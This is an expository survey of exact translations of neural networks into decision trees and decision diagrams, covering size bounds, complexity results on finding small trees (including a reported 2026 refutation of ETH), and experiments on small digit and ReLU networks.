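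Each combination takes little computation, but a long sequence of them may take a lot. If ten SDDs of size 100 are combined in sequence, the bound on combining them allows a result of size 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰. The O(nW) bound for single neurons therefore does not carry over to networks.

Shi and colleagues trained their networks with sigmoid activations, because training needs outputs that vary smoothly, and then replaced the sigmoids with step functions. The SDD exactly translates the resulting step-function network, but is only a surrogate for the original sigmoid network.

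### From ReLU networks to trees

A ReLU unit is on if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds its threshold. Otherwise, it is off and outputs 0. In either state, the output is a linear function of the inputs, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant.

*Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) uses the function |x − y| as an example, with x and y between 0 and 1. A network can compute it by adding the outputs of two hidden units, max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x).

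| max(0, x − y) | max(0, y − x) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| on | off | x − y |
| off | on | y − x |
| off | off | 0 (only if x = y) |
| on | on | impossible |

To turn this network into a tree, one tests whether each unit is on and writes the corresponding linear function at the leaf. Schlüter and colleagues then delete every test whose outcome already follows from the tests above it. For example, if x > y, the second unit must be off, so its test is deleted on that branch. On the other branch, the second test only separates out the case x = y, where both leaves give 0, so it can also be deleted. The resulting tree tests only whether x > y, and outputs x − y if so and y − x otherwise.

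Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, give a general construction called RENTT. The tree has one level for each hidden unit. By the time a path reaches a unit in the second layer, it has fixed the states of all the units in the first. Their outputs are then known linear functions of the network's input, so the new unit's weighted sum is linear in that input as well. The test for whether it is on has the form

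a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ > t

Each test's coefficients come from multiplying the weights of the layers, leaving out the units that are off. A path with different units off has different coefficients in its test for the same unit. After the test for the last hidden unit, the leaf stores the one remaining linear function. A network with hidden layers of two and three units has 2⁵ = 32 possible on/off patterns, so its tree has at most 32 leaves.

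Monke and colleagues extend the construction to other kinds of networks. A max-pooling layer becomes a series of comparisons, six for a patch of four values if the tree compares every pair. A recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step, needs one level for each unit at each time step. An activation function made of r straight pieces gives each node r branches. The tree can only approximate sigmoids and other curved functions, except at the output, where the leaf can apply the function to its result.

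The number of leaves can double with every hidden unit, so 20 units have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 conceivable patterns. How many can occur depends on the number of inputs. If a network has two inputs and 20 units in a single hidden layer, each unit divides the plane along a straight line, with the unit on at one side and off at the other. The first line makes two regions. Each new line crosses every earlier line at most once, so the kth line passes through at most k regions and splits each in two. The maximum is therefore

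1 + (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 211

A tree without impossible branches needs at most 211 leaves for this network. The same reasoning applies to networks with more inputs, where planes or hyperplanes replace the lines.

| Inputs | Most regions that 20 units can make |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21 |
| 2 | 211 |
| 3 | 1,351 |
| 10 | 616,666 |
| 20 or more | 1,048,576 |

The saving is enormous for a controller that reads two sensors, but it disappears for images, which have hundreds or thousands of inputs.

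To keep the tree manageable, the RENTT program builds only the branches that the training data reach. Monke and colleagues describe the result as equivalent to the network. Their proof establishes this for the full tree, but the smaller tree is equivalent only for inputs whose patterns occurred in training. The program can add a branch when an input with a new pattern arrives, which is enough to explain that input's output. Proving a property of all inputs still requires the full tree, because the missing branches may contain a violation.

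Even a small tree of this kind is hard to read, because each test on a 28 × 28 image uses a weighted sum of up to 784 pixels. Hada and colleagues could force most of the weights in their trees to zero because they were fitting a surrogate, but an exact translation has to keep every weight that affects the outcome. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that their trees are interpretable only in theory unless they are simplified further. They therefore use the linear function at the leaf to calculate how much each feature contributed to a given output. For x = 0.9 and y = 0.2, the network in the example outputs 0.7, to which x contributes 0.9 and y contributes −0.2.

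ReLU trees also lack the convenient standard form of OBDDs. A unit in a later layer has a different test for each pattern of states in the earlier layers, so the number of distinct tests may be exponential. Schlüter and colleagues estimate that putting all these tests in one fixed order would typically make the diagram doubly exponential in the number of neurons. They leave the tests unordered, so two equivalent networks can have different diagrams. To check whether two networks are equivalent, they subtract one diagram from the other and see whether the result is 0 everywhere. Any nonzero values show which inputs the networks differ on and by how much. This check still takes exponential time in the worst case.

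### Which classifiers translate into which

de Colnet and Marquis, in *On Translations between ML Models for XAI Purposes*, compare eleven ways of representing classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. For every pair, they establish whether an exact translation of polynomial size always exists. Besides single trees, the eleven include random forests, in which many trees each cast one vote, and boosted trees, whose votes have weights. They also include step networks with arbitrary weights, binary networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1, and DNNF circuits, which only have to be decomposable. OBDDs and SDDs are special kinds of DNNF circuit.

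| From | To | Always possible at polynomial size? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Random forest | yes |
| Random forest | Decision tree | no |
| Random forest | Boosted trees | yes |
| Boosted trees | Random forest | no |
| Boosted trees | Binary network | yes |
| Binary network | Boosted trees | no |
| Step network | Binary network | yes |
| Random forest | DNNF circuit | no |
| Binary network | DNNF circuit | no |

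Trees translate easily into networks, but some small networks have no small equivalent in trees of any kind. An example is the parity function, which is 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd. A network can compute it with two small layers of neurons, and an OBDD needs at most two nodes per input, one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far". Boosted trees for parity, however, must be exponentially large.

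The last row matters most for exact translation, and it follows from two other results. Some random forests have no polynomial-size DNNF circuit, and every random forest translates into a binary network of polynomial size. Some binary networks therefore have no polynomial-size DNNF circuit, and so no polynomial-size OBDD or SDD either. Each neuron in such a network has only weights of 1 and −1 and thus a small OBDD, so the large size must come from combining the neurons. Low precision makes single neurons easy to compile, but it cannot guarantee a small diagram for the whole network.

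High precision is also less important in networks than in single neurons, because extra neurons can make up for low precision. A weight of 13 can be split into 8 + 4 + 1, with a separate copy of the input for each part. A neuron whose weights are all powers of two has an OBDD of polynomial size, and de Colnet and Marquis convert this OBDD into a network with small weights. The new network may have many more layers, and they warn that the translation may be impractical.

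The map also shows which methods of analysis carry over. If every random forest can be translated efficiently into a network, a fast method for answering a question about networks would also work for forests, so any question that is hard for forests must be hard for networks. De Colnet and Marquis cite earlier work on nine kinds of question about explaining and checking classifiers, all NP-hard for random forests, and conclude that they are also NP-hard for boosted trees and networks.

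Every "no" in the table is a theorem that would hold even if P = NP. The NP-hardness of the nine questions is also a theorem, but it rules out fast methods only if P and NP are different, which nobody has proved. All these results concern the worst case. They show that no translation method can always produce a small diagram, but a particular trained network may still have one.

### How much smaller an SDD can be

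Since an OBDD is a special case of an SDD, the smallest SDD for a function is never larger than its smallest OBDD. For several years after SDDs were invented, nobody knew whether it could be exponentially smaller. Bova (2016) proved that it can in *SDDs are Exponentially More Succinct than OBDDs*, using the hidden weighted bit function. This function counts the 1s in the input and outputs the digit at that position. For example, 0110 and 1001 both contain two 1s, so the output is the second digit, which is 1 for 0110 and 0 for 1001.

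An OBDD for this function needs exponentially many nodes, whatever the order of its variables. Roughly speaking, the position of the decisive input depends on the total number of 1s, which is unknown until the end, so the diagram needs separate branches for a huge number of combinations of earlier inputs. An SDD can branch on whole conditions instead. Bova divides the inputs into 2n cases, such as "exactly three 1s, and the third input is 1". Each case has an OBDD of size O(n²), so the SDD has size O(n³). Like the separations in the table, this result needs no assumption.

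A step network with about 3n neurons can compute this function. For each i, one neuron checks whether there are at least i 1s, another passes on the ith input, and a third combines these signals to check whether there are exactly i 1s and the ith input is 1. The output neuron fires if this last check succeeds for any i. This network can be translated into an SDD of polynomial size, but every equivalent OBDD has exponential size. Bova's proof does not show how often trained networks compute functions of this kind.

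### What an exact translation preserves

Any question about a network's outputs has the same answer for an exact translation of the network. Such questions include which pixels are enough to determine a decision, how many inputs receive a given label, how many pixels must change to change the label, and whether the network is monotone.

An exact translation can lose the steps of the computation. For example, a second network for |x − y| has the hidden units max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x + 1). It doubles the output of the first unit, adds that of the second and subtracts 1. For x and y between 0 and 1, its second unit is on except at x = 1, y = 0, where its input is 0. The second unit of the earlier network is on only when y is greater than x. Yet both networks reduce to the same tree, which tests whether x > y, so it is impossible to tell from the tree which network it came from.

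Monke and colleagues write that their trees have the same inner logic as the networks. This is partly true of the full tree, because each level records the state of one unit. But simplifying the tree can delete this record, as the example shows. Even the full tree doesn't keep the layers' separate weights, because each test contains only their product. The SDDs of Shi and colleagues keep less of the network's inner logic, since they test only its inputs and have no nodes for hidden neurons.

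The order of the tests can also mislead. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) studies predictive equivalence, where different trees compute the same function. Its simplest example is "X₁ and X₂". A tree can test either variable first, and both orders are equally justified.

A common measure of a variable's importance ranks the variables in opposite orders for these two trees. The measure is the reduction in Gini impurity from testing the variable, where Gini impurity is the chance that two randomly drawn cases have different labels. If all four combinations of X₁ and X₂ are equally common, a quarter of the cases are positive and the impurity is 0.375. Testing X₁ first lowers the average impurity to 0.25, a reduction of 0.125. Testing X₂ next lowers it to 0, a reduction of 0.25. X₂ therefore seems twice as important as X₁ in this tree,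 and the reverse holds in the tree that tests X₂ first. Assuming instead that the top test matters most would give the opposite ranking in each tree, with no better justification.

In a larger example, McTavish and colleagues used 12 variables, only ten of which affected the label. They fitted three equivalent trees, and each variable's importance differed widely among them. Some of the ten relevant variables scored almost as low as the two irrelevant ones.

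Such duplicates are common in practice. For several datasets, McTavish and colleagues collected every tree with up to three levels of tests that performed almost as well as the best one. On the COMPAS data about rearrests, an average of 3,913 such trees remained after they removed the obvious duplicates, but these computed only 2,135 different functions. On breast cancer records, 11,990 trees computed 4,657 functions. These trees were trained directly on data, but an exact translation of a network has the same problem, because the network's function does not determine which equivalent tree a program will produce. An OBDD avoids this problem only once its variable order is fixed.

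McTavish and colleagues remove the arbitrary order by rewriting a tree as a list of all the minimal conditions that settle its answer. For "X₁ and X₂", the answer is yes if both are 1, no if X₁ is 0, and no if X₂ is 0. This list treats the two variables alike. It also gives an answer when X₁ is missing and X₂ is 0, whereas a tree that tests X₁ first does not. The rewriting is practical for trees with few leaves, but the underlying simplification problem is NP-complete, so the method may be too slow for the large trees that exact translation can produce.

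## Proofs about how hard a small classifier is to find

A network may have a small equivalent tree that nobody can find in a reasonable time. The size of the smallest tree depends only on the network's function. The time needed to find it also depends on what information the search program can get about the network, and on how much error and extra size are acceptable.

### The search problem

Let f be the network's function, which takes n yes-or-no variables and gives a yes-or-no answer. Suppose that some decision tree with s leaves computes f exactly. The task is to produce a tree T with at most s′ leaves such that

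Pr[T(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε

where the inputs x come from a stated distribution. T then has a fidelity of at least 1 − ε. In the strict version of the task, s′ equals s, so T must be as small as the known tree. In looser versions T may be larger.

An algorithm may see only random inputs and f's outputs on them. It may instead be able to query f, as TREPAN does, by choosing any input and getting the output. Or it may have a full description of f, such as the network's weights. An algorithm with the description can compute the answer to any query itself, so a task that is hard with the description is at least as hard with queries.

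Queries can make a small classifier much easier to find. Suppose that f depends on only 5 of 100 variables, so there are about 75 million possible sets of five. Given two inputs that get different answers, one can change half of the differing variables in the first to match the second, query the result, and continue with whichever original input gets a different answer from it. Each query halves the set of differing variables, so about seven are enough to find a variable that matters. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) uses this problem to show that extracting a function from a trained network can be much easier than learning it from data. When k of d variables matter, the number of queries grows with k log d and 2ᵏ, while learning from noisy examples probably takes time of order dᵏ.

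Decision trees are harder to find. The fastest known method for the strict version takes time 2^O(n), according to *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023). A 1989 algorithm by Ehrenfeucht and Haussler needs only n^O(log s), but its tree may also have that many leaves. With n = 100 variables and a tree of s = 64 leaves, n^(log₂ s) is already 100⁶, or a trillion.

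### NP-hardness even with full access

Koch and colleagues proved that the strict version is NP-hard even if the algorithm can use queries and may make a small constant share of errors. Their proof starts from another NP-hard problem, finding the smallest vertex cover of a graph. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them, and a vertex cover is a set of those points that includes at least one end of every line.

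The proofs turn a graph into a function with one variable per point. The answer is yes if exactly two variables are 1 and a line joins their points. For example, a graph might have four points in a row, with lines 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4. A decision tree for this function has a branch on which every test gives 0. If that branch tested only points 1 and 4, the inputs 0110 and 0000 would reach the same leaf, but the answer should be yes for 0110 and no for 0000. The branch therefore has to test at least one end of every line, so the points it tests form a vertex cover. In this graph, testing points 2 and 3 is enough.

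A small tree therefore reveals a small cover. Koch and colleagues pad the function so that the size of the cover largely determines the size of the tree, then choose a distribution under which even an approximate tree must be large. Anyone with the list of lines can answer queries about the function without knowing the cover. Earlier hardness proofs built the function from the solution to a puzzle, so nobody could answer queries about it without first solving the puzzle.

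The result holds even if the algorithm receives f as a decision tree. Shrinking a readable tree is therefore also hard, so the difficulty does not come from the opacity of neural networks.

A slightly larger tree would usually do just as well, but Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024), in *Superconstant inapproximability of decision tree learning*, proved that finding a tree within any constant factor of the smallest size is also NP-hard. They first showed that this is hard for a factor of 1 + δ, for some small δ. They then combined r separate copies of the function into one that outputs yes when an odd number of the copies do, which raises the factor to (1 + δ)ʳ. If δ were 0.01, 70 copies would turn a gap of 1% into a factor of two. The construction takes time n^O(r), which is polynomial for any fixed r.

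Both results rule out a polynomial-time algorithm if NP ≠ RP, that is, if no randomized algorithm can solve every instance of SAT in polynomial time. SAT asks whether some assignment of values makes a logical formula true. Under the stronger assumption that SAT has no randomized quasipolynomial algorithm (one that takes time 2^((log n)ᶜ) for some constant c), the factor rises to 2^((log s)^γ) for any γ below 1. That is more than any constant but less than any fixed power of s.

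### Bounds that relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A proof that rules out trees of any size needs a different assumption. In *Superpolynomial lower bounds for decision tree learning and testing*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2022) showed that even an algorithm given a full description of both f and the distribution needs time of roughly n^(log log s) when s = n and the error is 1/n, however large a tree it returns. This grows faster than any fixed power of n, but only slightly, since the exponent log log s is about 4.3 for a million leaves.

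The proof assumes the randomized Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). Under the ordinary ETH, solving 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause has three variables, takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0, where n is the number of variables in the formula. The randomized version extends this bound to algorithms that use chance.

Both are false. In October 2026, the AI company OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in time

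2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

apart from a polynomial factor. Lance Fortnow describes it in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science. Fortnow points out that the consequences of ETH may still be true. Nobody has found the fast tree-finding algorithm that the 2022 bound excludes, but the proof no longer gives a reason to think that none exists.

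Koch and colleagues also used a conjecture about Set-Cover, the problem of covering a set with as few of the given subsets as possible, to derive a bound of n^Ω(log s). This bound would make Ehrenfeucht and Haussler's algorithm essentially optimal. The new algorithm does not refute the conjecture, but the evidence cited for the conjecture in 2022 came from results that assumed ETH. Koch and colleagues' 2023 remark that finding the smallest tree takes exponential time has also lost its support, because it relied on the assumption that SAT takes exponential time.

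The NP-hardness results do not depend on ETH. The new algorithm is barely faster than exponential. With base-2 logarithms, the factor log log n / √(log n) is still about 0.97 for a million variables. The algorithm also does not speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity that it gives nothing new for Subset Sum, the puzzle about sums that makes neurons hard to compile. Subset Sum still takes about 2^(n/2) steps. P versus NP was still open in November 2026, when Fortnow predicted in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm would beat the SAT solvers in practice.

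One bound still holds for algorithms that see only random examples. In *Fast decision tree learning solves hard coding-theoretic problems*, Koch, Strassle and Tan (2024) ruled out polynomial-time algorithms even if the tree needs to be right only slightly more than half the time. They assumed W[1] ≠ FPT, which implies that no algorithm can find k mutually connected points in every graph of n points in time f(k) times a fixed power of n. ETH implies this assumption, so the refutation of ETH removes one argument for it but does not show that it is false. Some stronger bounds in the same paper assume ETH or Gap-ETH. Gap-ETH says that it takes exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates a constant share of the clauses. Gap-ETH is also false, because the new algorithm can make this distinction in less than exponential time.

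| Access to f | Size of tree | Time ruled out | Assumption | Refuted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| queries or description | smallest | polynomial | NP ≠ RP | no |
| queries | within a constant factor | polynomial | NP ≠ RP | no |
| queries | within 2^((log s)^γ) | polynomial | no randomized quasipolynomial algorithm for SAT | no |
| description | any | about n^(log log s) | randomized ETH | yes |
| description | any | n^o(log s) | Set-Cover conjecture | no |
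| random examples | any | polynomial | W[1] ≠ FPT | no |
| random examples | polynomial | n^o(log n) | Gap-ETH | yes |

Anyone who has the network can query it. Of the hardness results that still hold when queries are allowed, only the bound based on the Set-Cover conjecture rules out a fast algorithm that always returns a tree with at most s² leaves, where s is the number of leaves in the smallest suitable tree. If 20 leaves were enough, such an algorithm could return a tree with up to 400.

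### Networks whose features reveal the tree

Boix-Adserà asks what an algorithm can do when it can also look inside the network. The trees still test the network's input variables, unlike those of Hada and colleagues, which test features. The algorithm uses the features only to find which tests belong in the tree.

Let φ(x) be the list of activations of all the internal neurons on input x. Every path from the root of a tree to one of its nodes corresponds to a condition, which consists of the outcomes of the tests along the way. The five-test tree for the three-input neuron has 11 nodes and so 11 conditions. They range from the empty condition at the root, which always holds, to conditions at the leaves such as "not C, not A, and B". Boix-Adserà assumes that for each such condition S there is a list of weights w_S, of length at most τ (the square root of the sum of their squares), such that

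w_S · φ(x) = AND_S(x) for every input x

where AND_S(x) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. In other words, every intermediate step of the tree is a weighted sum of the network's features, with weights that are not too large. This is a form of the linear representation hypothesis.

A network can compute a small tree without meeting this assumption, because the assumption also restricts how the network computes its answer. For example, a network with only the three-input neuron has one activation, its output. When all three inputs are 0, the output and any multiple of it are 0, but the condition "not C" holds and should give 1.

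The algorithm first searches for conditions and then assembles them into a tree. The search starts with the empty condition and adds one test outcome at a time. With 100 variables, there are 200 conditions with one test. The algorithm fits a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations, to each condition on random inputs and discards the condition if the fit is poor. It then extends each remaining condition by every possible next test and probes again. The conditions on the true tree's paths pass every round, because each shorter part of a path is also a condition of the tree.

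The search stays manageable because the features can represent only a limited number of different conditions with small weights. Boix-Adserà proves that at most 2^(3k+4) τ²B² conditions with k tests can pass, where B is the largest possible length of φ(x). The number of variables d does not appear in this bound, although the number of possible conditions grows roughly as dᵏ.

For each condition found, the program then estimates the share of all inputs that satisfy it and get a yes from the network, minus the share that satisfy it and get a no. A leaf labeled "yes" adds this difference to the tree's score, and a leaf labeled "no" subtracts it. The total score equals twice the tree's fidelity, minus 1, so the tree with the best score also has the highest fidelity. The program works out the best subtree for each condition and each permitted size and reuses these subtrees in larger ones, so it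 does not need to try every tree.

If all inputs are equally likely, the running time is polynomial in the number of variables, the number of neurons, the size of the tree, 1/ε, τ and B. For other distributions, it is also polynomial in 2ʳ, where r is the depth of the tree. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves has depth 10, so 2ʳ is only 1,024. If all the splits are on a single path, a tree with the same number of leaves has depth 1,023, and 2ʳ is 2¹⁰²³.

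Unlike queries, a probe can confirm part of a tree before the rest is known. Queries show which variables affect the answer, but in the graph functions of Koch and colleagues, every point with a line affects it. The hard part is choosing which points to test first, and the answers don't directly show whether a choice was good. If the features represent the conditions of a small tree, they contain that information. This does not contradict the NP-hardness result, because the trees for those functions test every variable on some paths, which makes 2ʳ exponential.

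It is less clear that trained networks meet the assumption. Boix-Adserà cites many studies in which weighted sums of activations represented high-level features of the input, but the theorem requires this of every condition in the tree. Boix-Adserà tested this directly with random trees of depth 2 to 5 over 100 variables, training a five-layer network on examples labeled by each tree and then trying to recover the tree from the network. In each round, the program kept the k best-fitting conditions instead of applying a fixed standard of fit. At depth 3, keeping 50 was enough to recover all five trees. At depth 5, keeping 10 gave trees that were right on 69% to 81% of inputs. Keeping 1,000 gave four trees that were right on 100% of inputs, after rounding, and one that was right on 97%. This required about 540,000 probes out of 2.5 billion possible conditions.

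The true tree's conditions thus fitted better than nearly all the others, although this does not show that they fitted exactly. These networks had also learned from synthetic data that a small tree had labeled perfectly. Boix-Adserà left experiments beyond such data to later work.

### What the hardness means for practical methods

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular network may be much easier to translate. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow notes that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems, so a proof of NP-completeness is a reason to try other approaches rather than to give up. Similarly, Koch and colleagues observe that programs such as XGBoost, which combine many small trees, rely on finding trees that are slightly better than chance, and routinely find them even though the task is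 intractable in the worst case.

The difficulty of finding a small tree depends heavily on the input distribution. The hardness proofs use distributions that concentrate on awkward inputs. If all inputs are equally likely, a 2022 query algorithm by Blanc, Lange, Qiao and Tan finds a tree in time that is polynomial in n and only slightly more than polynomial in s. Looking for a rule set instead of a tree can also make the problem easier. If a monotone function has a tree of size s, a polynomial-time query algorithm finds a rule set for it with at most s rules.

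Most practical programs, including C4.5, are greedy, meaning they choose the test that looks best at the moment and never reconsider it. Hada and colleagues' method revises its tests by improving the nodes in turn, but it cannot guarantee the best tree either. *Decision Tree Learning on Product Spaces* (Moakhar, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a greedy method that measures each variable's influence, which is the chance that drawing its value again changes the answer. At each step, the method splits the leaf with the highest product of the probability of reaching it and the largest influence there.

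Influence can identify useful tests that other measures miss. If the answer is yes when exactly one of A and B is 1, testing A alone leaves the Gini impurity at 0.5, so the test scores zero on the kind of measure C4.5 usually uses. But redrawing A at random changes the answer half the time, so A's influence is high. A program that can query the network can estimate influence directly.

Moakhar and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the greedy tree when the variables are independent. If the best tree is perfectly balanced, the limit is (e/ε)^(D²), where D is the best tree's depth and ε is the error. When the best tree has eight leaves and the error is 5%, the limit is about 4 × 10¹⁵ leaves. No tree over n variables needs more than 2ⁿ leaves, so this limit is useful only with at least 52 variables. Many network features, such as two cut-offs on the same activation, also violate the independence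 assumption. The theorem therefore only weakly explains why greedy methods succeed. Moakhar and colleagues write that the 2022 bounds make some superpolynomial growth unavoidable and that they apply to uniform inputs, but those bounds concern worst-case distributions and relied on ETH.

A tree's fidelity to a network can be checked regardless of how the tree was found. If the two agree on 3,000 fresh random inputs, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on at most about 0.1% of inputs from that distribution. A failed search for a small tree is much harder to interpret. If a greedy program returns a tree with 10,000 leaves, the network may have no small equivalent tree, or the program may have missed one with 20 leaves. In general, there is no known fast way to determine which.

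## Experiments with exact translations of small networks

Several groups have tried exact translation on small trained networks, to find out whether the program finishes and what the resulting diagrams reveal.

### A network that tells 0 from 1

Shi and colleagues used 16 × 16 pixel images from the USPS collection of handwritten digits. They made every pixel black or white and trained networks to distinguish two digits, such as 0 and 1. Each network has two convolution layers, each of which applies one small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions. The first layer moves a 3 × 3 filter across the image in steps of two pixels and produces a 7 × 7 grid of activations. The second moves a 2 × 2 filter across that grid and produces a 3 × 3 grid. One output neuron combines these nine values into a label. All the neurons use step activation functions.

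This design is much easier to compile than one would expect for 256 pixels. No neuron has more than nine inputs, so even the method for arbitrary real-valued weights produces a tiny OBDD for each neuron. Each of the output neuron's nine inputs depends on a patch of only 5 × 5 pixels. The filters never cover the last three rows and columns, so at most 169 pixels can affect the label.

The 0-versus-1 network was 98.74% accurate, and its SDD had 5,900 nodes and 28,735 edges. A graph of that size is too large for a person to read, but a program can search it. Shi and colleagues took one correctly labeled test image of each digit and computed the shortest sufficient reason for its label. For the 0, the reason was three white pixels. If these three are white, the network outputs 0 whatever the other 253 pixels are, which covers about 10⁷⁶ images. The reason for the 1 was longer, with black patches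 to the left and right and two white pixels in the center.

Such short reasons make it easy to fool the network. Shi and colleagues kept the pixels in each reason and redrew the rest, so that the 0 looked like a 1 and the 1 looked like a 0. The network still gave both images their original labels, as the diagram guaranteed. Other pairs of digits gave similar results. High accuracy on test images had not revealed this weakness, because nobody writes a 1 that includes those three pixels.

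Shi and colleagues also used the SDD to study the network as a whole. For most pixels, turning the pixel white could change the label in only one direction, for example from 0 to 1 but never from 1 to 0. One block of pixels near the middle had no effect on the label, because the output neuron ignores one of the nine values. A program could also have found this by trying all 512 combinations of those values.

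### Two networks with similar accuracy

Shi and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on the digits 1 and 2, starting from different random weights. They then measured robustness, the smallest number of pixels that have to change before the label changes.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Nodes in the SDD | 1,298 | 203 |
| Mean robustness over all 2²⁵⁶ inputs | 11.77 | 3.62 |
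| Highest robustness of any input | 27 | 13 |
| Mean robustness over test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

In the three-input neuron, for example, six of the eight inputs need one change to alter the output and the other two need two, so the mean over all inputs is 1.25. A program cannot go through 2²⁵⁶ inputs one by one, so it starts with the diagram of all inputs labeled 1. It then builds a diagram of the inputs that keep this label after any single change, then one of those that keep it after any two changes, and so on until none are left. Counting the inputs in each diagram gives the mean for the label 1, and the same procedure works for the label 2. Building these diagrams can take exponential time, but it was feasible for both networks.

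The mean over all inputs gives little information about digits, because almost all of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images look like static, with about half of the pixels white and no visible shape. Even a million handwritten digits would make up only about one part in 10⁷¹ of the total.

Random images can also be much further than real images from the point where the label changes. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs of weight 1 and fires when at least 20 of them are 1. A random input has about 50 ones, so about 31 of them have to change to stop the neuron from firing. If the real images of the two classes have about 15 and 25 ones, five or six changes are enough. If the threshold were 50 and the real images had about 20 and 80 ones, the real images would be more robust than random ones. The mean number of changes needed over all inputs is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mean over real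 images.

Network 1's mean robustness is 3.3 times Network 2's over all inputs, but only 1.7 times on test images. For each digit, Shi and colleagues also found a test image that Network 2 labeled differently when a single pixel was changed.

The diagram was most useful for computing the mean robustness over all inputs, which is the less relevant of the two means. This mean requires counting, which is harder than finding the robustness of one image and is the main reason to compile the network. A SAT solver can find the robustness of one image without a diagram, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that such solvers scale to larger networks. The comparison involves only two networks, so it does not show that networks with small SDDs generally have low robustness.

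### The precision of the weights

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues replaced the whole network with a single neuron that takes all 256 pixels as inputs. The exact method is impractical for that many inputs, so they limited the precision of the weights. They trained the neuron ten times to distinguish images of 0 from images of 1. The average accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit of precision and 98.6% with two. The size of the OBDD grew exponentially with the number of digits of precision, as the theory predicts, and at five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory. Averages over all 45 pairs of image classes showed the same pattern.

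High precision thus took a lot of computation and barely improved the accuracy. But the task is also easy, since one neuron with two-digit weights was almost as accurate as the convolutional network, which has 59 neurons. Image networks in practical use have millions of neurons and solve problems that a single neuron cannot. The digit study shows what an exact diagram can reveal, but it is weak evidence that networks for harder tasks would have diagrams of a manageable size.

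### Binarized networks

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) translates binarized networks, in which every weight is 1 or −1. Each neuron fires if at least k of its n inputs have the value that counts toward firing. Its OBDD is a grid of k(n − k + 1) tests, which is at most 2,550 for 100 inputs. The program combines the neurons layer by layer, using only the combinations of activations that earlier layers can produce, and builds one diagram for each label.

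Zhang and colleagues trained twelve networks to recognize all ten digits in MNIST, another collection of handwritten digits. They shrank the images for most of the networks and made the pixels black or white. They tried to translate the five smallest networks' behavior on every possible input, with a time limit of eight hours.

| Pixels | Neurons in hidden layers | Accuracy | Time | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
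| 9 | 20 | 12.2% | almost 0 | 288 |
| 16 | 32 | 28.6% | 0.8 seconds | 18,864 |
| 16 | 64 and 32 | 25.1% | 28 seconds | 17,636 |
| 36 | 15 and 10 | 27.1% | 3 hours | 152.8 million |
| 64 | 10 | 49.2% | over 8 hours | – |

Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time, so every network that they translated completely was a poor classifier. They reached the limit at far fewer pixels than the 256 that Shi and colleagues handled in the USPS study. The connections between neurons are a likely reason, although the two studies also used different tasks and kinds of diagram. In the USPS networks, each neuron depends on a small patch of the image, whereas here every neuron in the first hidden layer depends on every pixel.

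For larger networks, Zhang and colleagues translated only the behavior near particular images. They chose ten test images, one of each digit, and for each one considered all images that differ from it in at most r pixels. One network had 784 input pixels, four hidden layers and an accuracy of 88.2%. Its diagrams for r = 2 took 5.5 seconds and had 3,128 nodes on average. For r = 6, they took about four minutes and had 2.9 million nodes. Each set for r = 6 contains about 3 × 10¹⁴ images, which is too many to test individually but a tiny fraction of the 10²³⁶ possible images.

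Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons per layer probably has the largest effect on the computational resources required. The number of pixels was not the main obstacle in these experiments. At r = 6, the program ran out of memory for all ten images on a network with 100 pixels and 100 neurons in its hidden layer, while the network with 784 pixels had 30 neurons in its first hidden layer. Across the eight larger networks, the program succeeded in all cases up to r = 4 but in only 48 of 80 cases at r = 6.

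These local diagrams are more relevant to practice than an average over static. For eight of the ten images, the 784-pixel network kept the correct label after any change of up to six pixels. It misclassified the unaltered 5, and changing one pixel could make it misclassify the 1. The result for each image is certain, but ten images are too few to estimate how common such weaknesses are.

Zhang and colleagues also compared their exact counts of misclassified images with estimates from the program NPAQ. Their own program was 5 to 1,340 times as fast as NPAQ. NPAQ's estimates are meant to be within a factor of 1.8 of the true count at least 80% of the time, but 26 of 115 (23%) were outside that range. This would have been hard to detect without exact counts.

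### ReLU networks

Monke and colleagues timed RENTT, their program for turning ReLU networks into trees, on networks trained with three small datasets about iris flowers, diabetes and cars. With x hidden neurons, RENTT's running time grew roughly as x^1.3 to x^1.5 and its memory use as x^1.7 to x^1.9. The running time of ECDT, an earlier program, grew roughly as x^19. Doubling the number of neurons would therefore make RENTT take less than three times as long and ECDT about half a million times as long. Monke and colleagues extrapolate that, for 10,000 hidden neurons, RENTT would need 3 to 30 minutes and 31 to 630 GB of memory, compared with the 96 GB on their computer.

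This slow growth is possible because RENTT leaves out branches that no data reach, so the tree cannot have more leaves than there are data points. With 1,000 data points, there are at most 1,000 paths, each with one test per hidden neuron, however many patterns of active neurons are possible. The measurements show that recording a network's behavior on its own data takes few computational resources, but not how large a complete translation would be.

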